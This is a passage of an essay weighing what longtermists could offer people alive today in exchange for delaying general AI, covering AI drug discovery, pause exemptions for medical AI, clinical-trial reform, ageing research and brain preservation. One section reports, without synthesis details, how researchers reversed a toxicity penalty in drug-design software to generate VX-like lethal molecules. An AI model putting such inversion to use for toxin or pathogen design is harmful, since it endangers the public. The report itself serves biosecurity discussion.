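As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker. The closest is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

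Depending on the definition, China was the first country to approve a drug developed with AI. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reported in September 2026 that Chinese regulators had conditionally approved mprosevir for mild to moderate COVID-19. Researchers first used a chemical method to narrow a library of 49 billion compounds to more than 100 candidates. An AI model then cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine performed well in tests. The team took three and a half years from finding the candidate to finishing its trials, but that speed was probably due as much to the disease as to the AI. COVID patients are easy to find and either recover or get worse within days, whereas a trial of a dementia drug takes years to show results.

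### How much of the promise depends on general AI?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a well-known essay from October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought it could prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan.

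Amodei was describing a system much like the general AI whose launch longtermists want to delay. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. It would act as a biologist, choosing experiments, directing people or robots in the laboratory, and inventing new methods, rather than merely analysing data. He thought a small number of inventions, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that AI could make such inventions at least ten times as often.

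He also argued that many trials take so long because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. The statistics support this. In a trial with the usual standards of certainty, each group needs roughly 16/d² patients, where d is the size of the benefit relative to how much patients normally vary. If d is 0.2, each group needs about 400 patients. If a better drug doubles d to 0.4, each group needs only 100, and enrolment at the same pace takes a quarter of the time. Regulators would still want enough patients to catch rare side effects, and follow-up for slow diseases would still take years.

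Narrow AI could speed up trials in the same way if it found better targets. Several groups are training models to predict how whole cells respond to a drug, which might help with Phase II, but no clinical results support this yet. The evidence so far suggests that narrow systems have shortened discovery by two or three years and may have increased the share of candidates that become medicines by about half. This is far less than Amodei's tenfold acceleration. If his account of where progress comes from is right, most of the gap is due to narrow systems' lack of scientific judgement.

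Longtermists therefore can't promise people alive today the medical advances described in Amodei's essay without general AI. They can promise something smaller, but only if they can deliver it without speeding up general AI.

### Can a pause make an exception for medicine?

Opponents of a pause often cite AI's medical benefits. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for an AI pause partly because AI is starting to produce medical breakthroughs. An exemption like the one proposed on LessWrong would partly answer that objection, but its author admitted that medical work might still contribute to general AI. How much it contributes depends on which work the exemption counts as medical.

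Some proposals already exempt narrow AI. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to stop the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless developers can show that the models are safe. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters, uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The proposal explicitly excludes systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

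Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the fullest case for this kind of division in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. "Tool AI" lacks at least one of these, so people stay in control of it. A protein model can be superhuman at its task and still be a tool, because it does one thing and only when a person asks. Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and forbid systems that combine all three properties. He expects tool AI to deliver most of the benefits people hope to get from general AI, including much of the medical progress.

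A limit on the computing power used in training would separate medical AI from general AI quite well. ESM3, a 2024 protein model and one of the largest of its kind, took roughly 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of PauseAI's limit and a thousandth of Aguirre's. Biological models could grow considerably before reaching either limit.

Medical AI is harder to separate from general AI in the way scientists now work. In 2025 Google described an "AI co-scientist" built on Gemini, its general-purpose model. It proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, used general language models in a system that suggested using a glaucoma drug to treat another common cause of blindness in old age. Both systems read the literature, form hypotheses and plan experiments. These abilities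 might help scientists work out whether a drug's target matters in patients, which is the question on which most drugs fail, but they are also among the abilities that make AI general.

If the exemption covers only existing general models, scientists could keep using them for drug research throughout the pause, and general AI would advance little. If it also lets developers train better general models for medicine, it would allow the work the pause is meant to stop. A company could train a stronger reasoning model, label it medical, and later use the same abilities to write software.

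Companies also have a commercial reason to give their AI tools more autonomy. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that a system able to choose its own actions will usually outperform one that only gives advice, so users keep handing over more control. A drug company whose AI picks and runs the next experiment would learn faster than one whose AI waits for a chemist. Over a long pause, companies might gradually turn their tools into the agents that Aguirre wants to forbid.

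Checking compliance would be hard as well. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international treaty to stop the most dangerous AI development, and acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. The same chips can train a protein model or a language model. An inspector can count the chips and measure how long they run, but would need access to the code or the data to learn what they are being used for. A large exempt medical sector would make cheating easier to hide, and would keep engineers and hardware ready to restart general AI development quickly.

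The most defensible exemption would allow biological models below a computing limit and let drug companies use existing general models, but forbid training new general ones for any purpose. If new general models would have been good at identifying which drug targets matter, patients alive today would lose that help, and Phase II trials would stay about as hard to pass as they are now. Campaigners would be overselling this exemption if they said it kept the medical benefits of AI.

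### Does medical AI help weapon makers?

Some narrow medical systems are dangerous, and a ban on general AI would not cover them. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported an experiment with their own drug-design software, which normally rewarded molecules that were likely to work and penalised toxic ones. They reversed the penalty, and in under six hours the software produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for being lethal. These included the nerve agent VX and new molecules that were predicted to be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, and anyone who wanted to use one would still have had to synthesise it.

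Biology has the same problem. A model that helps design a harmless virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells, or to evade the immune system, could also help someone design a harmful one. Longtermists think an engineered pandemic could end humanity, so a concession that made one easier to cause could add to the risk they are trying to reduce. Such a concession would also threaten the people alive today whom it was meant to help.

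Developers can limit the danger, but doing so holds back some medical work. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA. This made the model less useful for work on those viruses, both to vaccine designers and to attackers. Developers could also restrict the riskiest models to vetted laboratories, and companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders. A longtermist would find it hard to defend a medical exemption that lacked such rules.

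### What faster trials could add without AI

Clinical trials take up most of the time in drug development, so reforming them may help more than better software, and most of that reform needs no AI. IQVIA reports in its summary of the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) that the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials, citing the same research, reports that the time to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. The article, by an executive at IQVIA, which sells trial services, calls enrolment the biggest opportunity to speed up trials.

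If a drug goes through three trials at that average, enrolment alone takes about four years. Halving that time would save two years, roughly what AI saves in designing the molecule. Unlike faster design, faster enrolment would help drugs already in trials, which could reach patients within a ten-year delay.

The pandemic showed that treatments can be tested much faster than usual. In March 2020 British researchers set up the RECOVERY trial, which tested several treatments at once in ordinary hospitals. Doctors enrolled patients with a short online form, and most of the results came from existing health records. By June, after comparing more than 6,000 patients, the researchers knew that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. Makers of Covid vaccines overlapped their trial phases, and governments bought doses before anyone knew whether the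 vaccines would work. The first vaccines reached the public in under a year.

Few diseases offer the conditions of 2020, when hospitals had large numbers of similar patients, outcomes were clear within a month, and governments were willing to spend almost anything. A trial in Alzheimer's disease can use the same simple paperwork, but its results take much longer. Regulators could shorten the wait by accepting an early marker, such as the level of a protein in the blood, in place of survival. But a drug can improve a marker without helping patients, so some approvals would later prove mistaken. Faster review would save less time. The FDA aims to decide a standard application about ten months after accepting it for review, so even an instant decision would save less than a year.

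Trial reform has two advantages as a concession. It does not advance general AI, and it needs money that companies have little reason to spend. AI drug discovery already attracted $46 billion of investment and licensing deals in the first half of 2026, by PYMNTS's count, although several of the largest deals paid only 2 per cent of their headline value up front (Singh, 2026, *AI in drug discovery*). A longtermist donor's $50 million would still make little difference there. It might achieve more if spent on a standing network of hospitals ready to test cheap, unpatented drugs, since no company profits enough from those to pay for large trials.

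The benefit would still be modest next to what present people lose by waiting. In rich countries, the death rate at each age has fallen by roughly 1.5 per cent a year in recent decades. Some of that decline came from less smoking and better food, but even if medicine caused all of it, reforms that brought all new treatments forward by two years would leave death rates only about 3 per cent lower than otherwise. Barnett's estimate of about 680 million deaths over ten years would then fall by at most 20 million. Faster discovery by AI might double this benefit, but most of the extra would come after the ten years were over.

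## Can more money for research on ageing lower death rates in time?

Cancer, heart disease, stroke and dementia all become more common with age, so research on ageing aims to reduce them together, whereas nearly every drug trial targets one disease. From about the age of 30, an adult's chance of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years. A treatment that gave a 70-year-old the health of a 62-year-old would therefore halve her risk of dying, whatever was most likely to kill her. If such treatments arrived during a delay of general AI, fewer people would die before it ended, which is why some writers want longtermists to pay for the research.

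### One cure compared with slower ageing

The eight-year doubling also explains why a single cure adds less life than most people expect. If a cure prevents a fraction c of deaths at every age, the remaining death rates match those of people younger by about

8 × log₂(1/(1 − c)) years

and life expectancy rises by about the same amount. Preventing half of all deaths adds eight years. Cancer causes about one death in six worldwide, so ending it would add only about two. Most of the people it kills are old, and something else would kill them fairly soon.

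Published life tables give roughly similar estimates of how much life expectancy would rise if cancer were eliminated. *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging*, a 2023 review, cites a gain of about 2.2 years. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* reports larger gains for Japan in 1995, of 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women.

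*The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* (2012) estimates that curing all cardiovascular disease would add 2.87 years to life expectancy, arguing that patients saved from a heart attack often die of diabetes, cancer or Alzheimer's disease within a couple of years. That figure is probably low. Cardiovascular disease causes about a third of deaths, for which the formula gives nearly five years, and official US life tables for 1989 to 1991 gave almost seven. But even a gain of seven years would require a complete cure for the world's leading cause of death.

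*Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) groups 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which each does the most harm. Eliminating those that mainly strike infants would add 3.3 years to global life expectancy. Eliminating those of early adulthood would add 0.8 years, and those of later adulthood 1.2. Eliminating the diseases that keep getting more common with age, such as heart disease, type 2 diabetes and dementia, would add 17.4 years and take life expectancy above 90.

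The grouping is purely statistical, and Ashwin and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that the diseases share a biological cause or that anyone could alter such a cause. Even if research eliminated all these diseases, old people would still die of infections and other causes, so life expectancy would remain far below the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch of general AI. Eliminating the diseases could make a delay less deadly, but it couldn't replace what people hope to get from general AI.

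They also found that health gains grow faster than the reductions in disease that produce them. By 2050, halving these diseases would yield about 2.2 times the health gain of cutting them by a quarter, and ending them would yield 5.9 times as much. If gains were proportional, the figures would be 2 and 4. This happens because preventing deaths leaves more old people alive to benefit from the next improvement. It makes research money a weaker concession for a delay, since a ten-year wait would bring only the first improvements, which produce the smallest gains.

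*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) values an extra year of life expectancy gained by slowing ageing at $38 trillion. It models slower ageing by multiplying a person's age by a factor below one, so that health and the risk of death worsen more slowly. The estimate is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show how likely the research is to work.

### What the treatments have done in people

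Rapamycin, a drug that helps prevent organ rejection in transplant patients, has the best record of extending lifespan in animals. It blocks mTOR, a protein that drives cell growth when food is plentiful. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that starting mice on it in late middle age extended their maximum lifespan by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males.

In PEARL, the longest placebo-controlled trial of rapamycin in healthy older people, 114 people completed 48 weeks on a placebo or one of two weekly doses. The drug did not reduce fat around the organs, the trial's main measure, and side effects were about as common as on the placebo. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain, but with so many measures and so few people, those improvements could easily be chance. The capsules also delivered only about a third as much drug as the standard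 tablets.

RTB101, a related drug that also acts on mTOR, did no better than a placebo at preventing respiratory illness in a larger trial. The company resTORbio ran the trial in 1,024 people aged 65 and over, after an earlier one in 652 people had looked promising.

Another approach tries to remove senescent cells, which have stopped working properly but stay in the body and release inflammatory signals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay, describes them as "zombie-like". Clearing them makes old mice healthier. In people, the best-studied treatment combines dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, with quercetin, a plant compound. In a trial of 60 women past the menopause, reported in 2024, half took the combination on and off for 20 weeks. It did not slow the breakdown of bone, although a marker of bone formation rose briefly. Unity Biotechnology tested a different drug that targets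 senescent cells in 183 people with painful arthritic knees, and announced in 2020 that the injections relieved pain no better than a placebo.

Partial cellular reprogramming is more ambitious and has the least human evidence. Researchers switch on a few genes that are normally active in embryos, long enough to restore some youthful features to an adult cell but not so long that the cell loses its specialised type. In one experiment, very old mice that received the genes lived about nine weeks longer than untreated mice, which roughly doubled their remaining lifespan. The first human trial, by the American company Life Biosciences, involves fewer than twenty people with damaged optic nerves. When US regulators cleared the trial in January 2026, nobody had published results from treating people this way.

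The main danger of reprogramming is cancer, since a cell pushed too far back can grow without control. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), an essay co-written by a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that reprogramming the whole body could avoid serious side effects. The eye is a sensible place to begin because it is small and enclosed, but success there would be little evidence that reprogramming could reduce deaths.

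None of these trials was large or long enough to measure survival. The best-known proposal that might come closer is to give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and record new disease and deaths. Its organisers designed the trial in the mid-2010s, then spent years seeking tens of millions of dollars, because metformin is unpatented. With a longtermist donor's money, it could plausibly go ahead.

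The strongest recent evidence that a drug can lower deaths from many causes comes from semaglutide, which was developed to treat diabetes and then obesity, not ageing. In a trial of 17,604 overweight people with heart disease, 4.3 per cent of those taking it died within about three years, compared with 5.2 per cent of those on the placebo. That is 19 per cent fewer deaths, but everyone in the trial was already ill, so the effect on a whole population would be smaller.

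### How fast would death rates have to fall?

In the earlier example with a 20 per cent launch risk and Bostrom's death rate, the average person loses 98 expected years of life to a ten-year delay. Death rates would have to average about 37 per cent lower over the decade to cancel that loss. If they fell steadily from the first day, they would have to fall by about 9.5 per cent a year and end the decade 63 per cent lower. For someone with only ten years left to live, the average cut would have to be 84 per cent.

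Actual progress has been much slower. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tracked death rates in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. The chance of dying between 55 and 74 fell on average by 1.8 per cent a year for men and 1.5 per cent for women. The chance of dying between 75 and 84 fell by 1.4 per cent a year for men and 1.6 per cent for women. In the 2010s, the decline for ages 55 to 74 slowed to 1.2 per cent a year for men and 0.7 per cent for women.

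The required fall is therefore about six times as fast as the usual one. Because death rates double with every eight years of age, a fall of 1.5 per cent a year adds about two months to life expectancy each year. Death rates would have to fall by 8.3 per cent a year to add a full year every year, which enthusiasts call longevity escape velocity. So a ten-year delay would leave someone with Bostrom's death rate no worse off only if human-led medicine passed escape velocity as soon as the delay began.

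Younger people would need a much smaller fall, and many would need none.

### Are lives close to a limit?

Demographers disagree about whether life expectancy can keep rising even at its past pace. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel pointed out that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, repeatedly passing limits that experts had proposed.

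S. Jay Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow. He told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted this would happen early in this century, as medicine ran out of easy ways to "manufacture time". In 2024 they found that gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990, and they called radical life extension implausible this century. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the biologist William Mair noted that average life expectancy in the countries studied had risen while maximum lifespan had not.

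Other work also finds a slowdown. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* found that gains slowed after 2011 in every country it studied except Norway. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used six methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Life expectancy in the leading country had risen by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938, and they forecast gains 37 to 52 per cent smaller for the later births. Gains still slowed when they doubled the forecast improvement in death rates.

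More than half of that slowdown, however, comes from deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare that there is little left to gain. In the example of Switzerland, people over 60 account for only 5 per cent of the slowdown. It is no loss to a 70-year-old deciding whether to accept a delay that infant mortality has little further to fall.

Bonnet and colleagues found that life expectancy in Europe's leading regions kept rising at a nearly constant rate, by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. The slowdown came mainly from regions that had fallen behind, such as parts of Germany. This is further reason for optimism, because a biological limit should have slowed progress in the leading regions first. But the pace in those regions is only about a fifth of escape velocity for men and an eighth for women.

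Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* makes a different objection to Olshansky. Past trends come from medicine that treated the consequences of ageing, so they may be a poor guide to treatments that attack its causes. Olshansky and his colleagues already allow for this, because they called radical extension implausible unless someone can markedly slow biological ageing. The disagreement is therefore about whether the new treatments will work, which demographic data can't settle. So far the human trials give Fight Aging!'s view little support, though they were too small to refute it.

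### What would $200 billion a year buy?

Much less is spent on ageing research than on medicine or AI. The US National Institute on Aging had a budget of about $4.5 billion in 2024, out of nearly $48 billion for the National Institutes of Health. Most of the institute's money went to Alzheimer's disease and related work, and only around $350 million to the basic biology of ageing. Altos Labs, the best-funded private company in the field, started in 2022 with $3 billion to spend over several years. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, mostly in AI data centres, and planned about $725 billion for 2026.

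*A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that moving the money spent on building superintelligence into longevity research would raise that field's funding at least a hundredfold and would probably "solve longevity" faster. In a related online discussion, a supporter of the idea put AI research at about $200 billion a year and longevity research at well under $10 billion. Those figures imply an increase of at least twentyfold. The increase would reach a hundredfold only if longevity research were defined narrowly enough that current spending on it was about $2 billion.

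The post gives two reasons to doubt that superintelligence would defeat ageing quickly. AI companies trained language models on billions of examples of human writing, but no comparable record exists of what happens inside ageing bodies. Users can also tell within seconds whether an answer is good, whereas a drug's effects on ageing take years or decades to appear. A commenter replied that a superintelligence could run trillions of tests on tiny tissue samples, experiment on short-lived animals and perhaps simulate human biology. The post's author called this wildly speculative.

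Human researchers with $200 billion would also lack the data and have to wait for people to age. They could spend some of the money on collecting the missing records, which might be the best use of it, but the results would come slowly. Another participant in the related discussion thought investment in general AI would do far more to solve longevity, because humanity is not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand.

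Alzheimer's research is a partial test. The National Institutes of Health raised its yearly spending on dementia research about sixfold, from $0.6 billion in 2015 to roughly $3.8 billion in 2024. In that time lecanemab, one of the first drugs to slow the disease, reached patients. In a trial of 1,795 people it slowed decline by 27 per cent over 18 months, a small difference in daily life. The drug came mostly from earlier work, and the new money may still lead to better treatments. But within a decade the increase had not produced a treatment that greatly changed the disease.

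Drug companies worldwide spend roughly $300 billion a year on research. Even if this spending accounted for the whole of a 1.5 per cent yearly fall in death rates, another $200 billion, equally productive, would add only one percentage point. In the example above, that would recover about 12 of the 98 years lost, even if the benefits began at once. To reach the required yearly fall of 9.5 per cent, the new spending on ageing would have to be eight times as productive as the drug industry's. That is conceivable if a few treatments slow ageing itself, but no result in humans yet suggests it.

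A forum writer who compared ageing research with malaria nets reached a more hopeful result. About 100,000 people die of age-related causes each day, slightly more than one a second, so bringing the end of ageing forward by one second would save about one life. A charity that distributes nets saves a life for about $5,500. Research would therefore be as cost-effective as nets if $173 billion brought the end of ageing forward by a year. The writer thought anyone should believe that this sum would be enough, but gave no evidence that it would.

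At that price, ten years of spending at $200 billion would bring the end of ageing forward by about eleven and a half years. Whether this helps people alive today depends on when ageing would otherwise end. Someone who is now 75 gains nothing if the cure arrives in 2088 instead of 2100.

The forum claim therefore holds only under strong assumptions about what AI can't do. If a safe general AI could cure ageing soon after launch, as Bostrom assumes, it would extend the lives of present people far more than spending the same money directly on ageing research would. If it couldn't, present people would lose much less from a delay and would need a smaller concession. Direct research, however, carries almost no risk of killing everyone.

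### Would a credible prospect be enough?

The writer who first proposed placating AI builders with longevity research thought it would probably not help if general AI was going to arrive within ten years. A delay improves its chances somewhat. If general AI would otherwise come in five years and a bargain delayed it by ten, researchers would have fifteen. Given how long trials take, that might be enough to test drugs already in human use, such as rapamycin and metformin, but probably not enough for cellular reprogramming.

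One reply is that people can change their behaviour once they expect a treatment, before it exists. One forum writer imagines a combination of treatments greatly extending the lives of laboratory mice in the late 2020s, followed by a surge in funding and, in the mid-2030s, a drug that adds five to ten years to human life. Someone who expected that drug after seeing the mouse results would already have more to lose from an AI catastrophe. Another writer fears that many people now ignore the dangers of superintelligence because they see it as the only route to a cure for ageing. A striking result achieved without superintelligence might change their minds.

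Promising more money for research on ageing works best as a concession to young people, who need it least because they are unlikely to die during a delay. A 30-year-old in a rich country has more than a 95 per cent chance of living another fifteen years, so a treatment expected then is worth nearly as much to her as one available now. A 75-year-old has roughly a one in three chance of living that long. A treatment expected in fifteen years does not lower his risk of dying next year, and his best hope may still be an early launch of general AI.

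AI builders are mostly young. On the figures used above, a healthy 25-year-old gains about 180 expected years from a ten-year delay, even with no progress against ageing. Those who still want to hurry must think the launch risk is low, doubt that safety work will reduce it, or care about something besides their own lifespan, such as their parents, their careers or beating a rival. Better longevity research would ease their worry about their parents if it came soon enough, but it wouldn't change the other reasons.

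Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, put $180 million of his own money into the longevity company Retro Biosciences, but this has not visibly made him less eager to develop AI. Politicians and company owners may be more likely to be swayed by longevity research. They are older, would be among the first to get new treatments, and might otherwise support faster AI as a last chance to avoid death. The original proposer suggested that they could become more cautious and regulate AI more strictly.

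### Does the argument prove too much, or backfire?

The proposer worried that the same reasoning would support any medical research, and he cited the drug industry as evidence. The industry is large, skilled and well paid for success, but it has not produced large, steady yearly gains in life expectancy. If research labelled "longevity" were clearly a better way to extend life, companies would presumably have moved into it already.

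This is a good objection to favouring research because it is labelled as ageing research, and semaglutide supports it. The concession could still work, because people alive today have no reason to care which field saves them. The objection suggests that longtermists should judge projects by how many deaths they could prevent before general AI is launched. The World Health Organization estimated in 2023 that if all countries treated high blood pressure as well as the best performers do, they could prevent 76 million deaths by 2050. That is an average of nearly three million a year, using old, cheap drugs. No ageing treatment now in trials can be expected to prevent as many within a decade.

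A better reason to spend on ageing specifically is that companies have little incentive to pay for the metformin trial or for long studies of markers that could show early whether a drug slows ageing. If such a marker proved reliable, later trials could be shorter. Donors who funded this work might help every later treatment arrive sooner, though few of those treatments would reach people who die in the first years of a delay.

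The proposer also worried that longer careers would mostly help the field that makes AI more powerful. Critics added that the wealth from a healthier workforce might be invested in AI, and that talented people no longer needed to treat the diseases of old age might move into that field. The proposer answered that safety researchers would live longer too, and that medicine and AI attract different people.

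Over a delay of ten or fifteen years, even a perfect treatment for ageing would add hardly any working years to researchers' careers, because few researchers in their thirties die or retire within that time. It would matter more over several decades, by which time safety researchers would be ageing as well. A more immediate problem would be that AI builders who don't expect a catastrophe might treat the first effective drug as proof that ageing is curable, and build general AI faster to complete the cure.

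## Could preserving the dying for later revival replace speed?

Preserving the dying for possible revival could help people who would not live through a delay, whereas research on ageing mostly helps those who would. If preservation worked, someone who died during the delay would lose only the years spent in storage, so people would have much less reason to want general AI soon. A woman who died in the third year of a ten-year delay could be revived after general AI was launched safely and live for centuries, like the people who had survived.

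Bostrom mentions that superintelligence might run human minds on computers, but his timing model counts every death before launch as final. One advocate of preservation finds this odd, arguing that a superintelligence able to cure every disease and reverse ageing could probably also restore someone whose brain had kept its structure. That holds only if the brain still contains the person's memories and character, because even a superintelligence could not recover lost information.

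### What the methods keep and destroy

Cryonics, the older method, dates from 1967. A cryonics team usually starts once a doctor or nurse has pronounced the person dead. It packs the body in ice and may use blood thinners and chest compressions to keep some blood moving. Surgeons then connect tubes to the large blood vessels and replace the blood with a cryoprotectant, a chemical mixture that hardens into a kind of glass when cooled instead of forming ice crystals. The team then cools the body, or only the head, and stores it in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where decay practically stops.

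During cryopreservation, the cryoprotectant draws water out of the neurons, which shrink and lose their shape. Once the tissue has turned to glass, it contracts as it gets colder and can crack. Where the cryoprotectant doesn't reach, ice forms and tears the tissue.

Preservative often fails to reach brain tissue because the brain's smallest blood vessels begin to close within minutes of the heart stopping. Max Harms, in *Nectome* (2026), estimates that after 15 minutes at normal temperature most of the brain is more or less permanently cut off. Cooling slows this, and doctors have revived people who spent an hour or more in icy water without a heartbeat. But Harms thinks it 90 per cent likely that most cryonics clients waited over a day between legal death and preservation. He thinks some information probably survives in such brains, but well short of what would preserve an intact person.

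The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth doubted that cryonics kept the brain's wiring intact, even in good conditions. He co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered prizes for preserving an animal's whole brain with its synapses, the connections between neurons, still visible. By 2015 the cryonics companies' methods had failed this test in the laboratory, and Hayworth wanted the companies to stop selling their services until they succeeded in animals. Aurelia Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy won both prizes, with a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018.

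In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, researchers first pump glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde, through the blood vessels. It links neighbouring proteins and locks the cells' structure in place. The researchers can then add a cryoprotectant without the tissue decaying, and cool the brain for storage. Afterwards, a scientist with an electron microscope can trace each connection to the neurons it joins.

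Fixing the brain in this way also kills it. Electrical activity stops, the chemical differences that drive it disappear, and warming the brain would not restart it. Revival would require either undoing the chemical links molecule by molecule, or scanning the brain and running a working copy on a computer, which researchers call whole brain emulation. Older cryonics doesn't create these links, so future doctors might in principle repair and restart the original brain, but it seems to lose more of the wiring.

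### Nectome's offer

Song founded Nectome to use the method on people, and the company opened advance sales in March 2026. Its LessWrong post *Less Dead* gives the conditions. Staff must start within 12 minutes of a quick death, so the company takes no emergency cases. Clients must be terminally ill, travel to Oregon and use medical aid in dying, in which a doctor prescribes lethal drugs that the patient takes without help.

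Under Oregon's law, this takes a matter of weeks. Two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live. The patient makes a spoken request, signs a written one before witnesses, and repeats the spoken request at least 15 days after the first, unless death is likely to come sooner. On the chosen day, the patient drinks the lethal drugs in a room like a living room, with family nearby. A nurse pronounces death perhaps 50 minutes later. In the next room, staff connect tubes to the heart's arteries, wash out the blood and pump fixative through the whole body.

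Nectome expects the body to stay stable for months at room temperature, long enough for an ordinary open-coffin funeral. In one test, its scientists kept a preserved rat brain at 60°C for about 12 hours and could still trace the connections. After the funeral, the body goes into long-term storage at −32°C. With cryoprotectant in the tissue, neither ice nor cracks form at that temperature, and the company believes it is cold enough to keep the body stable for centuries. Clients can also say in advance whether they would accept revival as a computer copy, and whether they want cremation if the company is about to lose control of their body.

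The full price is $250,000. Until the end of April 2026 buyers could pay $100,000 instead, or buy a $20,000 card that takes 10 per cent off the price at once and a further 9 points each year. A cardholder who died after five years would still owe $112,500, and one who died after ten years would owe nothing. Harms's figures for other providers, from April 2026, show how unusual the offer is:

| Provider | Method | Price | People preserved |
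|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | Cryoprotectant, liquid nitrogen | $80,000 for the head, $200,000 for the body | about 250 |
| Cryonics Institute | Cryoprotectant, liquid nitrogen | $28,000, with no emergency team | about 250 |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | Aldehyde, then a refrigerator or liquid nitrogen | $36,000 to $59,000 | 21 |
| Nectome | Aldehyde and cryoprotectant, −32°C | $250,000 | none |

Sparks, which is also in Oregon, accepts people who have been dead for days. It acknowledges that it can't yet reliably preserve the connections throughout a whole human brain. One of its scientists replied to Harms that no organisation in the world has met that standard.

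Harms is a sympathetic inspector. He works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has been a cryonics enthusiast all his adult life and belongs to Alcor. He flew to Portland in March 2026, met the whole team and bought two of the $20,000 cards, which he thinks he might be able to resell at a profit. Nectome later hired him to write more about its work. An earlier review of the method by the researcher Andrew Critch led the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give the company about half a million dollars.

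Harms nevertheless reported several reasons for doubt. The pigs in Nectome's experiments were young and healthy, and as far as he knew none had died from swallowed drugs. Human clients will be old and ill, often with clogged arteries, and dying may take hours. He estimated a 45 per cent chance that full preservation will fail in at least a quarter of cases, and a 75 per cent chance that the company will lose significant parts of many early clients while it learns.

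Nectome's finances also worried Harms. He estimated it spends $1 million to $1.2 million a year and had about $750,000 at the start of 2026. A group of investors had recently pulled out without explanation, and nobody on the staff had a background in marketing, law or finance. Song expected thousands of preservations a year within a few years, but Harms was 94 per cent sure she was wrong.

### What do neuroscientists and doctors think?

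The peer-reviewed journal *PLOS One* published two surveys on whether preservation could work, both designed by people with an interest in the answer. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University has written a book in favour of preservation, for which Song advised on costs. Emil Kendziorra runs the cryonics company Tomorrow Bio, and Andrew McKenzie works for an Oregon non-profit that offers brain preservation.

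For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. They emailed 273 researchers who study how the brain physically stores memories, and 3,830 people listed in the booklets of a general neuroscience conference. Only 12.1 per cent of the specialists and 7.3 per cent of the others replied, despite the offer of gift cards worth $75 and $20. About a quarter of those who replied didn't finish. The low response rates leave room for bias, since people who find the subject silly or exciting may have been more likely to answer.

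The surveyed neuroscientists gave a median estimate of 41 per cent for the chance that a brain successfully preserved with the aldehyde method would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Their answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. Many thought that decoding memories would require recordings of the brain at work as well as its preserved structure.

A preserved brain might keep some memories and lose most of the rest, so Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked about emulation. The median estimate of the chance that scientists could in theory build a copy that reproduced the original's memory-related behaviour was 40 per cent, or 62 per cent if they had recorded that brain's cells during life. Making such recordings might therefore be a cheap way to improve any preservation scheme, if anyone can find a way to do it safely in patients.

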